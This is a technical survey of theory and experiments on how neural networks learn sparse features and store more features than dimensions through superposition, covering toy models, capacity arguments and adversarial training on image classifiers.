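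## What networks provably learn from data built out of sparse features

No training algorithm can make a property of the data rare, so theorists who study sparse features usually build them into the data. In the standard model, an input is

x = Mz + ξ.

Each column of the matrix M is a fixed pattern, each entry of the vector z is the strength of one pattern, and ξ is noise. The entries of z are the features, and most of them are zero in any one input. The network is trained on x without access to M or z, and the question is whether its weights still come to point along the columns of M.

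### Sparse coding of natural images

The model comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They assumed that a patch I of an image is a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, and conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Their algorithm minimizes

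‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ),

where S is a penalty that favours a few large weights over many small ones. One of the penalties they tried was |a|, the L1 penalty that SAEs use. For each image, the algorithm finds the best weights aᵢ. Over many images, gradient descent adjusts the patterns.

On artificial images made from a few known patterns, the algorithm recovered those patterns, even when they overlapped. On patches from ten nature photographs, it learned 192 patterns, most of them small oriented edges like those the cells respond to most strongly. The weights were more sharply peaked at zero with the learned patterns than with random ones, with a kurtosis of 20 compared with 7. Even random patterns give a high kurtosis because the penalty pushes weights towards zero whatever the patterns are. A sparse code is therefore evidence of sparse data only if it is sparser than the code the same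 method produces with random patterns.

Olshausen and Field thus used sparsity both as a conjecture about images and as a term in the loss. Later proofs about neural networks also assume sparsity in the data, but they analyse training with ordinary losses. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) were especially interested in codes with more patterns than dimensions, whereas most of the later proofs, including the main theorems below, assume at most as many patterns as dimensions.

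### Why a classifier would separate the features

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies a classification task whose label is the sign of w* · z, a weighted sum of all the features in which each has roughly equal influence. Without noise, a single direction in the input, Mw*, would give this sum exactly, so separate features are useful only because of the noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 features with perpendicular directions of length 1. In each input, 28 of them are on, with values of 1 or −1 at random, and every feature has weight 1 in the label. The sum of the features is typically about √28, or 5.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each direction changes the sum by about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, nearly twice the signal. But if a neuron receives the input along just one direction and outputs zero for values between −½ and ½, it will almost always be active when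 its feature is on and inactive when it is off. Adding up the outputs of 10,000 such neurons, one per feature, leaves only the noise from the 28 active ones, about 0.1 × √28, or 0.5.

This argument depends on sparsity, because if all the features were on, no neuron could be ignored and the thresholds would remove nothing. The argument shows that separate features make a good solution, but not that gradient descent finds it.

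### How a neuron comes to specialize

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it does, approximately, for a network with one hidden layer. Neuron i computes

ReLU(wᵢ · x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ · x − b),

which is zero unless wᵢ · x is above b or below −b. The network adds up the neurons' outputs, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights.

At the start, the weights are small and random, so each neuron has a small random component along every feature's direction. With 10,000 features, a neuron's largest component is typically around 4 standard deviations, and it exceeds 4.3 in only a minority of neurons. The proof uses neurons with one component above a threshold and all others below a slightly lower one, about 4.31 and 4.30 standard deviations in this example. The large component's sign must also agree with the label. If the network has slightly more neurons than features, every feature has at least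 one such neuron with high probability.

The threshold turns this small advantage into a large one. Suppose a neuron's weights have components of 1.1 along feature 1 and 1.0 along feature 2, and the threshold is 1.05. An input with only feature 1 on activates the neuron, and the update adds a multiple of feature 1's direction to its weights, which increases the first component. An input with only feature 2 on doesn't activate the neuron, so its weights don't change. The gap between the two components therefore widens. Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket, since the random starting weights determine which feature each neuron ends up with.

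In the proof, Allen-Zhu and Li raise the threshold by hand during training instead of letting gradient descent set it. They justify this by noting that neurons in a real image classifier also become active less often as training proceeds. They say that gradient descent would raise the threshold by itself under a particular kind of noise, but leave out the proof. The main theorem therefore explains how neurons specialize when their activity becomes sparse, but assumes part of that sparsity.

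### The dense mixture

The neurons don't become perfectly pure. Consider a neuron that is active exactly when feature j is on. Each update adds a multiple of y·x, where y is the label. All the features that are on in an input have the same average correlation with the label, so on average the update adds equal amounts of each. Feature j is on in every input that activates the neuron, while any other feature is on in only about k/d of them, where k is the number of active features and d the total. The weights therefore grow along

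Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ Mᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture and prove, under more general assumptions, that its components are roughly of size k/d.

In the example, k/d is 0.0028. The mixture has 9,999 components of this size, so its length is 0.28 and the neuron's weights point about 16 degrees away from Mⱼ. This has little effect on ordinary inputs, because only 27 of the other features are on and their contributions partly cancel. But an attacker can add a small amount of every feature at once. A perturbation a tenth as long as the signal Mz, spread evenly over all 10,000 directions and opposed to the label, shifts the network's total output by about 4.3, more than the typical output of about 3. If the neurons were pure, the same perturbation would shift the output by 0.15.

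Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training on sparse data produces neurons that are each dominated by a single feature but systematically contain a small mixture of others. The mixture arises because gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label, whether or not it is useful. A network with pure neurons would classify equally well, but they say gradient descent would add the mixture even if training started from the pure directions. Overfitting doesn't explain the mixture, because the theorem allows unlimited data and includes weight decay. Overlap between features doesn't explain it either, because their directions are perpendicular.

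### Removing the mixture

In adversarial training, each step first perturbs the inputs to raise the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. The perturbations activate the dense mixtures, which raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network then resists small perturbations, including those from attacks not used in training, if the training attack was good enough. The weights change by only a small fraction of their length, so most of each feature was already present before adversarial training. The theorem shows only that the mixtures no longer have much effect, not that the final weights equal the columns of M.

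The experiments trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, a ResNet-34 classified 93.9% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4/255. Adversarial training from random weights gave 61.4% accuracy under attack and 82.3% on unaltered images. Adversarial training that started from the ordinarily trained network gave 61.9% under attack and 83.9% on unaltered images.

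These results fit many theories of adversarial examples. A more specific prediction is that perturbations against an ordinary network should be dense when written as sums of features, and those against an adversarially trained network sparser. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this using the adversarially trained network's weights in place of the features. They also reconstructed images from these weights with at most about 4% of the coefficients nonzero on average, and needed more coefficients with the ordinary network's weights. This supports the idea that adversarial training purifies features. It supports x = Mz less strongly, because a large enough set of patterns can sparsely approximate many kinds of data.

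### Contrastive learning and the choice of augmentation

This kind of result can also be proved without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same input and different ones to different inputs. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) applies this method to the same data model, but with a noise vector much longer than the signal vector. The paper proves that what the network learns depends on how the two copies differ.

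If the two copies are identical, the network can match them most easily by their noise, since it is large and unique to each input. The representation of an input then points in almost the same direction as the representation of its noise alone, and a linear classifier trained on these representations fails at tasks that depend on z. If a random mask instead gives half of the coordinates to one copy and the rest to the other, the neurons learn the sparse features.

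A case with four coordinates shows why. Let the input be z(½, ½, ½, ½) plus independent noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, and let z² average 0.01 because the feature is rare. The copies are twice the first two coordinates and twice the last two. Compare a neuron along the feature's direction with one along (½, −½, ½, −½), which sees only noise. The average product of a neuron's responses to the two copies measures how much it helps to match them:

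| | Feature direction | Noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1.01 | 1 |
| Masked copies | 0.01 | 0 |

When the copies are identical, a feature direction and a noise direction are almost equally useful, and a high-dimensional input has far more noise directions than features. Masking removes the noise because the noise values in the two halves are independent, while the feature is visible in both.

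Masking can preserve dense features as well as sparse ones, provided they affect all coordinates together, as the overall colour of a photograph does. If z were always 1 or −1, for example, the feature direction would score 1 with masked copies, a hundred times more than the rare feature. In Wen and Li's experiments, networks trained with cropping and resizing alone still learned dense mixtures of colours. When the researchers also distorted the colours at random, the neurons in most layers of an image classifier fired more sparsely. The theorem gives sparse features because the only dense component of its data is noise that masking can remove.

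Next-token prediction doesn't use augmented copies, and nobody chooses which properties of a text to disrupt. Wen and Li found that neurons in their supervised networks fired sparsely whichever augmentations they used, so augmentation isn't the only possible cause of sparse activity. Their contrastive proof doesn't explain that result.

### Finding what the label needs

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study how a network finds a few relevant features among many. Each pattern is either present or absent in an input. The label depends only on how many of the k relevant patterns are present, and the other patterns are background. For example, the label might be positive if that number is odd.

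The network starts with its neurons in pairs that cancel, so its output is zero and all examples have equal influence on the first update. Each neuron then moves along the average of y·x over the inputs that activate it. With many patterns, no single one has much effect on whether a neuron is active, so the update's component along each pattern is roughly proportional to that pattern's correlation with the label. By assumption, this correlation is the same positive number for all relevant patterns and zero for the rest. After one step, the neurons therefore point roughly along plus or minus the sum of the relevant patterns.

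Small errors along the many background patterns can still overwhelm this signal, but the second step reduces them. In a simulation with 100 patterns, 5 of them relevant, a classifier trained on the neurons' outputs reached about 52% accuracy after one step and about 100% after two.

A method that never changes its hidden features does much worse. Suppose it has N features, chosen before seeing the data, and a linear classifier on top whose weights have length at most B. Shi and colleagues prove that, for some data set in their family, its loss is at least

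p(1 − √(2N) B / 2ᵏ),

where p is the probability that a background pattern is present. With k = 41, a million features and B = 1,000, the loss is within a millionth of p. The reason is that there are a huge number of possible sets of relevant patterns, and features fixed in advance can't suit them all. The lazy regime has this weakness, because training there hardly changes the hidden features.

Training also needs structure in the data. If each pattern appears independently with probability one half, and the label is whether the number of relevant patterns present is odd, no single pattern correlates with the label and the first update contains no useful information. Shi and colleagues prove that in this case no efficient algorithm in a broad class, including the usual forms of SGD, can do noticeably better than guessing.

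This theorem is about relevance rather than sparsity. In the simulation, each background pattern was present in half of the inputs. The neurons also don't separate the relevant features. If every neuron points along their sum, an input with only pattern 1 produces the same activations as an input with only pattern 2, so no probe could tell them apart. In the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li, noise made it useful for the network to separate its features, whereas here the label depends only on how many relevant features are present.

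### The premises side by side

All three proofs concern networks with one hidden layer. In the table, d is the number of features.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Wen and Li | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | All features independent | All features independent | Background features independent; relevant ones may depend on each other |
| Directions in M | Perpendicular | Perpendicular | Perpendicular |
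| Active features per input | Fewer than about √d | About log log d | Up to half of the background features |
| Number of neurons | Slightly more than d | Slightly more than d (d^1.01) | At least d, and at least of order k¹² |
| Starting weights | Small and random | Small and random | Random, in pairs that cancel |
| Loss | Logistic, with a penalty on weights | Contrastive, with weight decay | Hinge, with weight decay |
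| Set by hand | Threshold | Threshold and augmentation | Noise in the neurons, step sizes |
| Neurons learn | Mostly one or a few features each | Mostly one or a few features each | The sum of the relevant features |

Independence is the least plausible of these premises for language, where features such as royalty, crowns and palaces tend to occur together. It is also important to the proofs, because nothing in the data distinguishes two features that always occur together.

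The results depend less on the directions being perpendicular. Allen-Zhu and Li say that their results extend to an incoherent M, whose columns overlap only slightly, and Shi and colleagues prove such a version. Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular directions to show that the dense mixture doesn't come from overlap. But if M has no more columns than rows, the input has no more features than dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each feature.

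### Transformers and next-token prediction

Recent proofs about transformers often assume a different kind of sparsity. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) includes a task in which the answer depends on a few input positions, which are the same for every input. To learn the task, the network has to learn which positions matter, but it doesn't have to separate several features that share one activation vector.

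*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) varies the sparsity of the rules that generate text. Two hidden symbols each produce a pair of tokens, and a transformer predicts the fourth token from the first three. The third token comes from the same hidden symbol as the fourth, while the first two are informative only through the other hidden symbol. The transformer learned these two dependencies in separate stages when the grammar was dense and had 48 symbols, but the loss fell in a single step when the grammar was sparse. Sparse structure can therefore change the order in which a transformer learns, but the experiment measured only prediction, not whether the transformer represents hidden symbols as directions.

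The closest match to x = Mz is *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (2024), which treats words as sparse combinations of concepts and analyses a transformer with both attention and a nonlinear layer. It studies how the transformer learns a task from examples in the prompt. Because it assumes that different concepts already have perpendicular directions in the input, the linear structure is a premise of the analysis.

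Theorems about next-token prediction itself make other simplifications. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) assumes a one-layer transformer and perpendicular token embeddings, which require at least as many dimensions as tokens. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) mainly studies the best possible solution given unlimited data. In that solution, tokens that occur in indistinguishable contexts tend to share a representation, but the paper does not establish which of many nearly equivalent solutions training would find. None of these results proves that next-token training gives sparse features separate directions.

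### Is language built this way?

The theorems show that training can find, or at least preserve, sparse features when the data contain them. Theoretical papers tend to take it as a working assumption that the data do contain them. Wen and Li call sparse coding a "provisional" model and support its use for language by citing work on word senses. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that each input has only a few of the many possible features.

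For text, it is unclear what form the data model should take. A language model's input at each position is one token from a large vocabulary, so x = Mz holds trivially if z has a single 1 and M contains the token embeddings. But the features that interest interpretability researchers, such as sentiment or truth, are properties of whole passages. The input isn't a sum of these features, and a network has to compute them before it can represent them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that classical sparse coding describes data, whereas the superposition account applies the same equation to a network's activations. A theorem about data therefore doesn't automatically apply to activations.

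SAEs trained on language models do find sparse codes, but their penalty favours such codes whatever the data, as it did for Olshausen and Field's random patterns. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores fail to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. This may be because text is sparse and even a random network preserves some of its structure, or because the SAE and the scoring method produce the appearance of features. The first explanation would support the premise that text is built from sparse features, while the second would undermine the evidence for it, so these scores can't show whether the premise is true. A better test would measure how often independently defined properties of text occur, and how strongly they depend on each other, without using a network's activations.

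Even if language fits the model, the neurons in the first two proofs differ from those in the superposition account. The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, like those in Wen and Li's, have enough neurons for every feature to get at least one that responds mostly to it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that this is impossible when there are many more features than neurons, so neurons must respond to several features. Overlap can also arise by chance. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which several features happened to align with the same neuron early in training and gradient descent then reinforced the overlap. The same amplification can therefore produce specialized or mixed neurons, depending on the starting weights.

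## When a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Most of the proofs about sparse features are for networks with at least one neuron per feature. A layer with fewer dimensions than features must either leave some features out or let their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues designed a small network in which we can calculate which option gives the lower loss.

### The toy model

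The network's input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimizes the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

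This set-up assumes sparsity and linearity, so only superposition can emerge from training. Its loss also rewards the network for recovering every feature, whereas a language model's loss rewards only features that help predict text.

### Two features in one dimension

With n = 2 and m = 1, W consists of two numbers. Setting W = (1, 0) uses the only dimension for feature 1 and drops feature 2. Setting W = (1, −1) stores both as an opposed pair, with h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose both features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S.

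If the network drops feature 2, its best output for that feature is the average value, p/2. The expected loss is then the variance of the feature,

p/3 − p²/4.

With the opposed pair and no offsets, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are correct if at most one feature is active. If both are active, the larger value comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Each error therefore equals the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is

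p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3.

| Each feature is active on | Loss if one is dropped | Loss of the opposed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The opposed pair is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Its advantage grows as the features become rarer, because a dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, while the pair causes one only when both features are active. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the pair is better only when p is below 16%.

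The result depends on the ReLU. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second output would be −1 without it. Elhage and colleagues show that for a linear version of the network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. In the linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total loss. With the ReLU, an input on which only feature i is active, at full strength, contributes ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)² to the second sum. Negative inner products then add nothing to the loss, and a negative offset can cancel small positive ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the same contrast in terms of decoders. As two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both, but a linear decoder can't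 recover more than half of each.

### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

In the trained networks, each feature had its own dimension, shared one with other features, or had a vector of almost zero length. Small changes in sparsity or importance could switch a feature between these states. Each state has its own loss curve, and the state with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two curves cross. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

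Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

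Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.31 if they have length 1, and the ReLU doesn't remove this interference. An offset of −0.45 and vectors of length 1.20 would remove it when a single feature is active at strength 1. But a feature of strength ½ would then come out as 0.28, so the offset reduces interference but also shrinks weak signals.

To study larger networks, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

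Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

This is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

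A network can place several of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so that features interfere only with others in the same shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these patterns are at least partly specific to their model.

### A budget of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the three outcomes as the result of dividing a limited capacity among features. They call Dᵢ the capacity of feature i and show that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this, and a whole dimension if even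 the last small amount reduces it by more.

Partial shares therefore require diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity were worth more than the previous one, it would be best to give whole dimensions to some features and nothing to the others. To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that performs a computation instead of recovering its input. Its target is Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and an offset. The expected loss is

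(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where k is the average of x⁴, the fourth moment. For variables with mean 0 and variance 1, this is also the kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually close to its mean but occasionally very far from it.

With two features of v = 1 and a single neuron, dropping one feature gives a loss of k − 1. If the features share the neuron, the best squared length for each is (k − 1)/(k + 1), and the loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing is therefore better exactly when k is greater than 3, and the same threshold applies to any number of features. When k is above 3, features with vᵢ greater than some cutoff λ get a whole dimension, those with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) are dropped, and the rest share. Features share when vᵢ is between λ/4 and λ for k = 9, and between about λ/50 and λ for k = 100.

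In this model, superposition can be optimal even when features are not strictly sparse. A feature that equals c or −c on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest has k = 1/p, so it meets the condition for sharing if it is active on less than a third of inputs. A variable with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, also meets the condition because its kurtosis is 6, although it is almost never exactly zero.

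Scherlis and colleagues prove that whenever a network uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks that don't interfere with one another. Their quadratic network always has one large block with little internal order, whereas the ReLU network tends to form many small ones. The regular polygons therefore depend on the architecture and don't follow from superposition alone.

### Arrangements that use the whole budget

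*Spectral Superposition* describes these blocks using the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. In its main example, a three-dimensional layer represents five features. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the axis by 2, so the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. A unit-length feature vector in an eigenspace with eigenvalue λ has capacity 1/λ. The first three features therefore have capacity 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, for a total of 3.

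The paper's main theorem is that if the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, m, every feature must lie within a single eigenspace. The capacity of feature i equals ‖wᵢ‖²/κᵢ, where κᵢ is an average of the eigenvalues of F, weighted by how much of wᵢ's squared length lies in each eigenspace. The reciprocal of an average of different positive numbers is smaller than the average of their reciprocals. If we replace every 1/κᵢ with the average of the eigenvalues' reciprocals, using the same weights, the total becomes exactly m (assuming F has full rank). A feature spread over more than one eigenspace would therefore make the true total smaller than m.

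The theorem also implies that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover all directions in that subspace equally. Regular polygons are tight frames, but so are many irregular sets of vectors, so the theorem limits the possible arrangements without determining a single one. It also doesn't establish whether training uses the whole budget. We can compute F for a layer of a language model, but we know which feature each column of W represents only in a toy model.

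### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, study the same ReLU network with 10,000 features, of which about 50 are active in each input. All features are independent, equally important and, in the main experiments, equally frequent. In narrow layers, training still divided them into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and one with vectors of length near zero. The first group always had more members than the layer had dimensions, so there was superposition even in the narrowest layers. The first group was larger in wider layers, and eventually included every feature.

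The width at which this happens follows from comparing the cost of leaving a feature out with the cost of representing it. Let E be the average number of active features and n the total number. The strengths of active features are uniform between 0 and 2, so their squares average 4/3, and a feature that the network leaves out costs about (4/3)(E/n). To estimate the alternative, Guo and colleagues assume that the represented vectors have equal lengths and overlap like random ones. The squared cosine between two of them is then about 1/m on average, so the interference on each feature has a variance of about (4/3)E/m. With the best offset and length, representing every feature costs approximately

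(2/3) (E²/nm) log(n/E)

per feature. Dividing this by the cost of leaving a feature out gives E log(n/E)/2m. The critical width is therefore proportional to E log(n/E), an expression also known from the theory of recovering sparse signals. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 265, up to a constant factor. With a million features it would be 495, so a hundred times as many features require less than twice the width.

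Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to E and hardly depends on m. Well above it, the loss is roughly proportional to E²/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. The trained networks followed these predictions closely. When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and needed a larger width to represent them all, but its loss was lower than with equally frequent features.

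The theory applies when E is large but much smaller than n. It also requires the features to be independent, because otherwise the interference would not behave like random noise. If the theory holds for a real network, a missing feature may be just as useful as those the network represents, since even identical features can end up in different groups.

### Where training ends up

Gradient descent may not reach the arrangement of features that theory predicts has the lowest loss. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the best result, because gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four, leaving it out and arranging the others in two opposed pairs gave a lower loss than arranging all five in a pentagon,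 but some training runs still ended in the worse arrangement.

The starting offsets can also affect how easy a network's neurons are to interpret, even when the loss function stays the same. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares two ways to get monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature each, instead of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated ones. One adds an L1 penalty on activations to the loss function. The other leaves the loss function unchanged and starts training with negative offsets. The second method achieved about the same loss and monosemanticity as the best network trained with the penalty.

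In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough to give each feature its own. An informal report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network with at least as many hidden neurons as features. The network resembles the toy model but has no offsets and adds an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Exactly one feature is on in each training input.

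At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Apart from constant factors, the size a of a weight belonging to feature i changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)a − λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The reconstruction loss increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has just one neuron left, usually the one on which it had the largest weight at the start.

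Two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features can keep it. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

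n²/2 · 1/m · 1/2 = n²/4m.

For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula. Making the layer somewhat wider therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the expected number falls below 1 only above 16,384 neurons.

An opposed pair still minimizes the reconstruction loss. Because its two features are never on together, it reconstructs every training input perfectly, and the random starting weights only determine which of many perfect solutions training reaches. If both features could be on at once, an opposed pair would add reconstruction error, as in the one-dimensional example. One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* therefore predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The authors replied that the assumption matters, but argued that unrelated features do rarely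 occur together in practice. They acknowledged that an L1 penalty on activations is uncommon in ordinary training.

Opposed directions also reveal a problem with the formal definition of superposition. The matrix of inner products for such a pair has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it has no inverse. The test that Elhage and colleagues proposed therefore classifies this network as being in superposition, even though it has at least as many dimensions as features. The test detects overlap but can't show that a lack of dimensions caused it.

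### Unfinished training that looks like superposition

Overlap can also be a sign that training stopped too early. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition at 99% sparsity, and about 8% at 95%. After 8,000 steps none did, and the loss was close to zero. At 99% sparsity, each feature is active in one in a hundred inputs, so its vector receives few useful updates. Superposition would be most useful for the sparsest features, which are also the slowest to train.

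The preprint, by the independent researcher Bal, is based on three runs per setting, but its explanation is simple and anyone can test it by training for longer. This test is harder to run on a language model, where some features may occur only a few times in the training data. Their directions could overlap with others just because training had little opportunity to separate them.

Bal also reports an apparent additional form of superposition, called "diffuse sharing", in networks with 160 features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity, but the result looks like the full representation that Guo and colleagues describe. Each feature's vector was long (its squared length averaged 1.40), yet Bal calculated its dimensionality as only about 0.08, too low to count as represented. Bal's formula for dimensionality has ‖wᵢ‖² in the numerator instead of ‖wᵢ‖⁴. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 corrects for this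 and gives 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally.

Superposition may speed up training in some conditions. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law. Without superposition, the networks learned frequent features first and rare ones much later. When a fixed random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions, the networks learned them in parallel. For a long stretch of training, their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, regardless of how uneven the frequencies were. But the matrix imposed superposition from the start, so the experiment can't explain how superposition emerges. The compressed networks also had a ReLU and offsets that the others lacked.

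### When interference helps

The theories above assume that features are independent. One feature's activity then carries no information about another's, so interference is at best harmless. In real text, features are often correlated, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them.

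Take three features of a text: it mentions a cat, it mentions a dog, and it mentions a pet. Suppose that no text mentions both animals and that "pet" is on exactly when one of the other two is. A layer with two dimensions can place the cat and dog directions 120 degrees apart, with the pet direction halfway between them, and give each a squared length of 2/3. The inner products are:

| | Cat | Dog | Pet |
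|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dog | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When a text mentions a cat, "cat" and "pet" are both on. The output for "cat" is 2/3 from its own direction plus 1/3 from interference by "pet", which makes 1. The output for "dog" is −1/3 from "cat" plus 1/3 from "pet", which makes 0, and the output for "pet" is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. All three are correct without a ReLU. Without the interference from "pet", the output for "cat" would be only 2/3.

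Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear decoder can recover the features even though their directions overlap. The decoder can do this because the three features vary in only two independent ways. If the data lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a network can reconstruct them exactly with a matrix WᵀW that projects onto that subspace, which is principal component analysis. A researcher who counts cats, dogs and pets as separate features will find more features than dimensions, though one could object that this isn't really superposition, since the layer has as many dimensions as there are independent quantities to store.

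Elhage and colleagues also studied correlated features, which tended to have perpendicular directions in their networks when there were enough dimensions. The difference comes from the data. In their experiments, correlated features switched on together but took unrelated values, so one value couldn't replace the other. If two such features had to share one dimension, the network kept only their sum and lost their separate values.

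### Why weight decay favours correlated arrangements

In the cat and dog example, the squared lengths of the three directions add up to 2, the number of dimensions. For any projection onto m dimensions, they add up to m, because the trace of WᵀW (the sum of its diagonal entries) is both the total squared length and the rank of the projection. If a network instead relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature has to supply its own signal, so its vector needs a squared length of about 1, and the total is close to the number of features.

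Weight decay penalizes this total. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the total would be about 1,000 if the network used correlations and about 10,000 if it represented every feature by filtering. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect weight decay to favour using correlations, especially in narrow layers. Real data only approximately lie in a small subspace, so using correlations leaves some error. A negative offset and a ReLU can remove part of that error, and a network can combine the two strategies.

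One simulation used the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues with 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months. The feature directions formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, formed opposed pairs with six to ten, and were perpendicular with 12. The same data can therefore produce three geometries depending on the network's width, and only the circle shows the cyclic correlation.

### Ten thousand words

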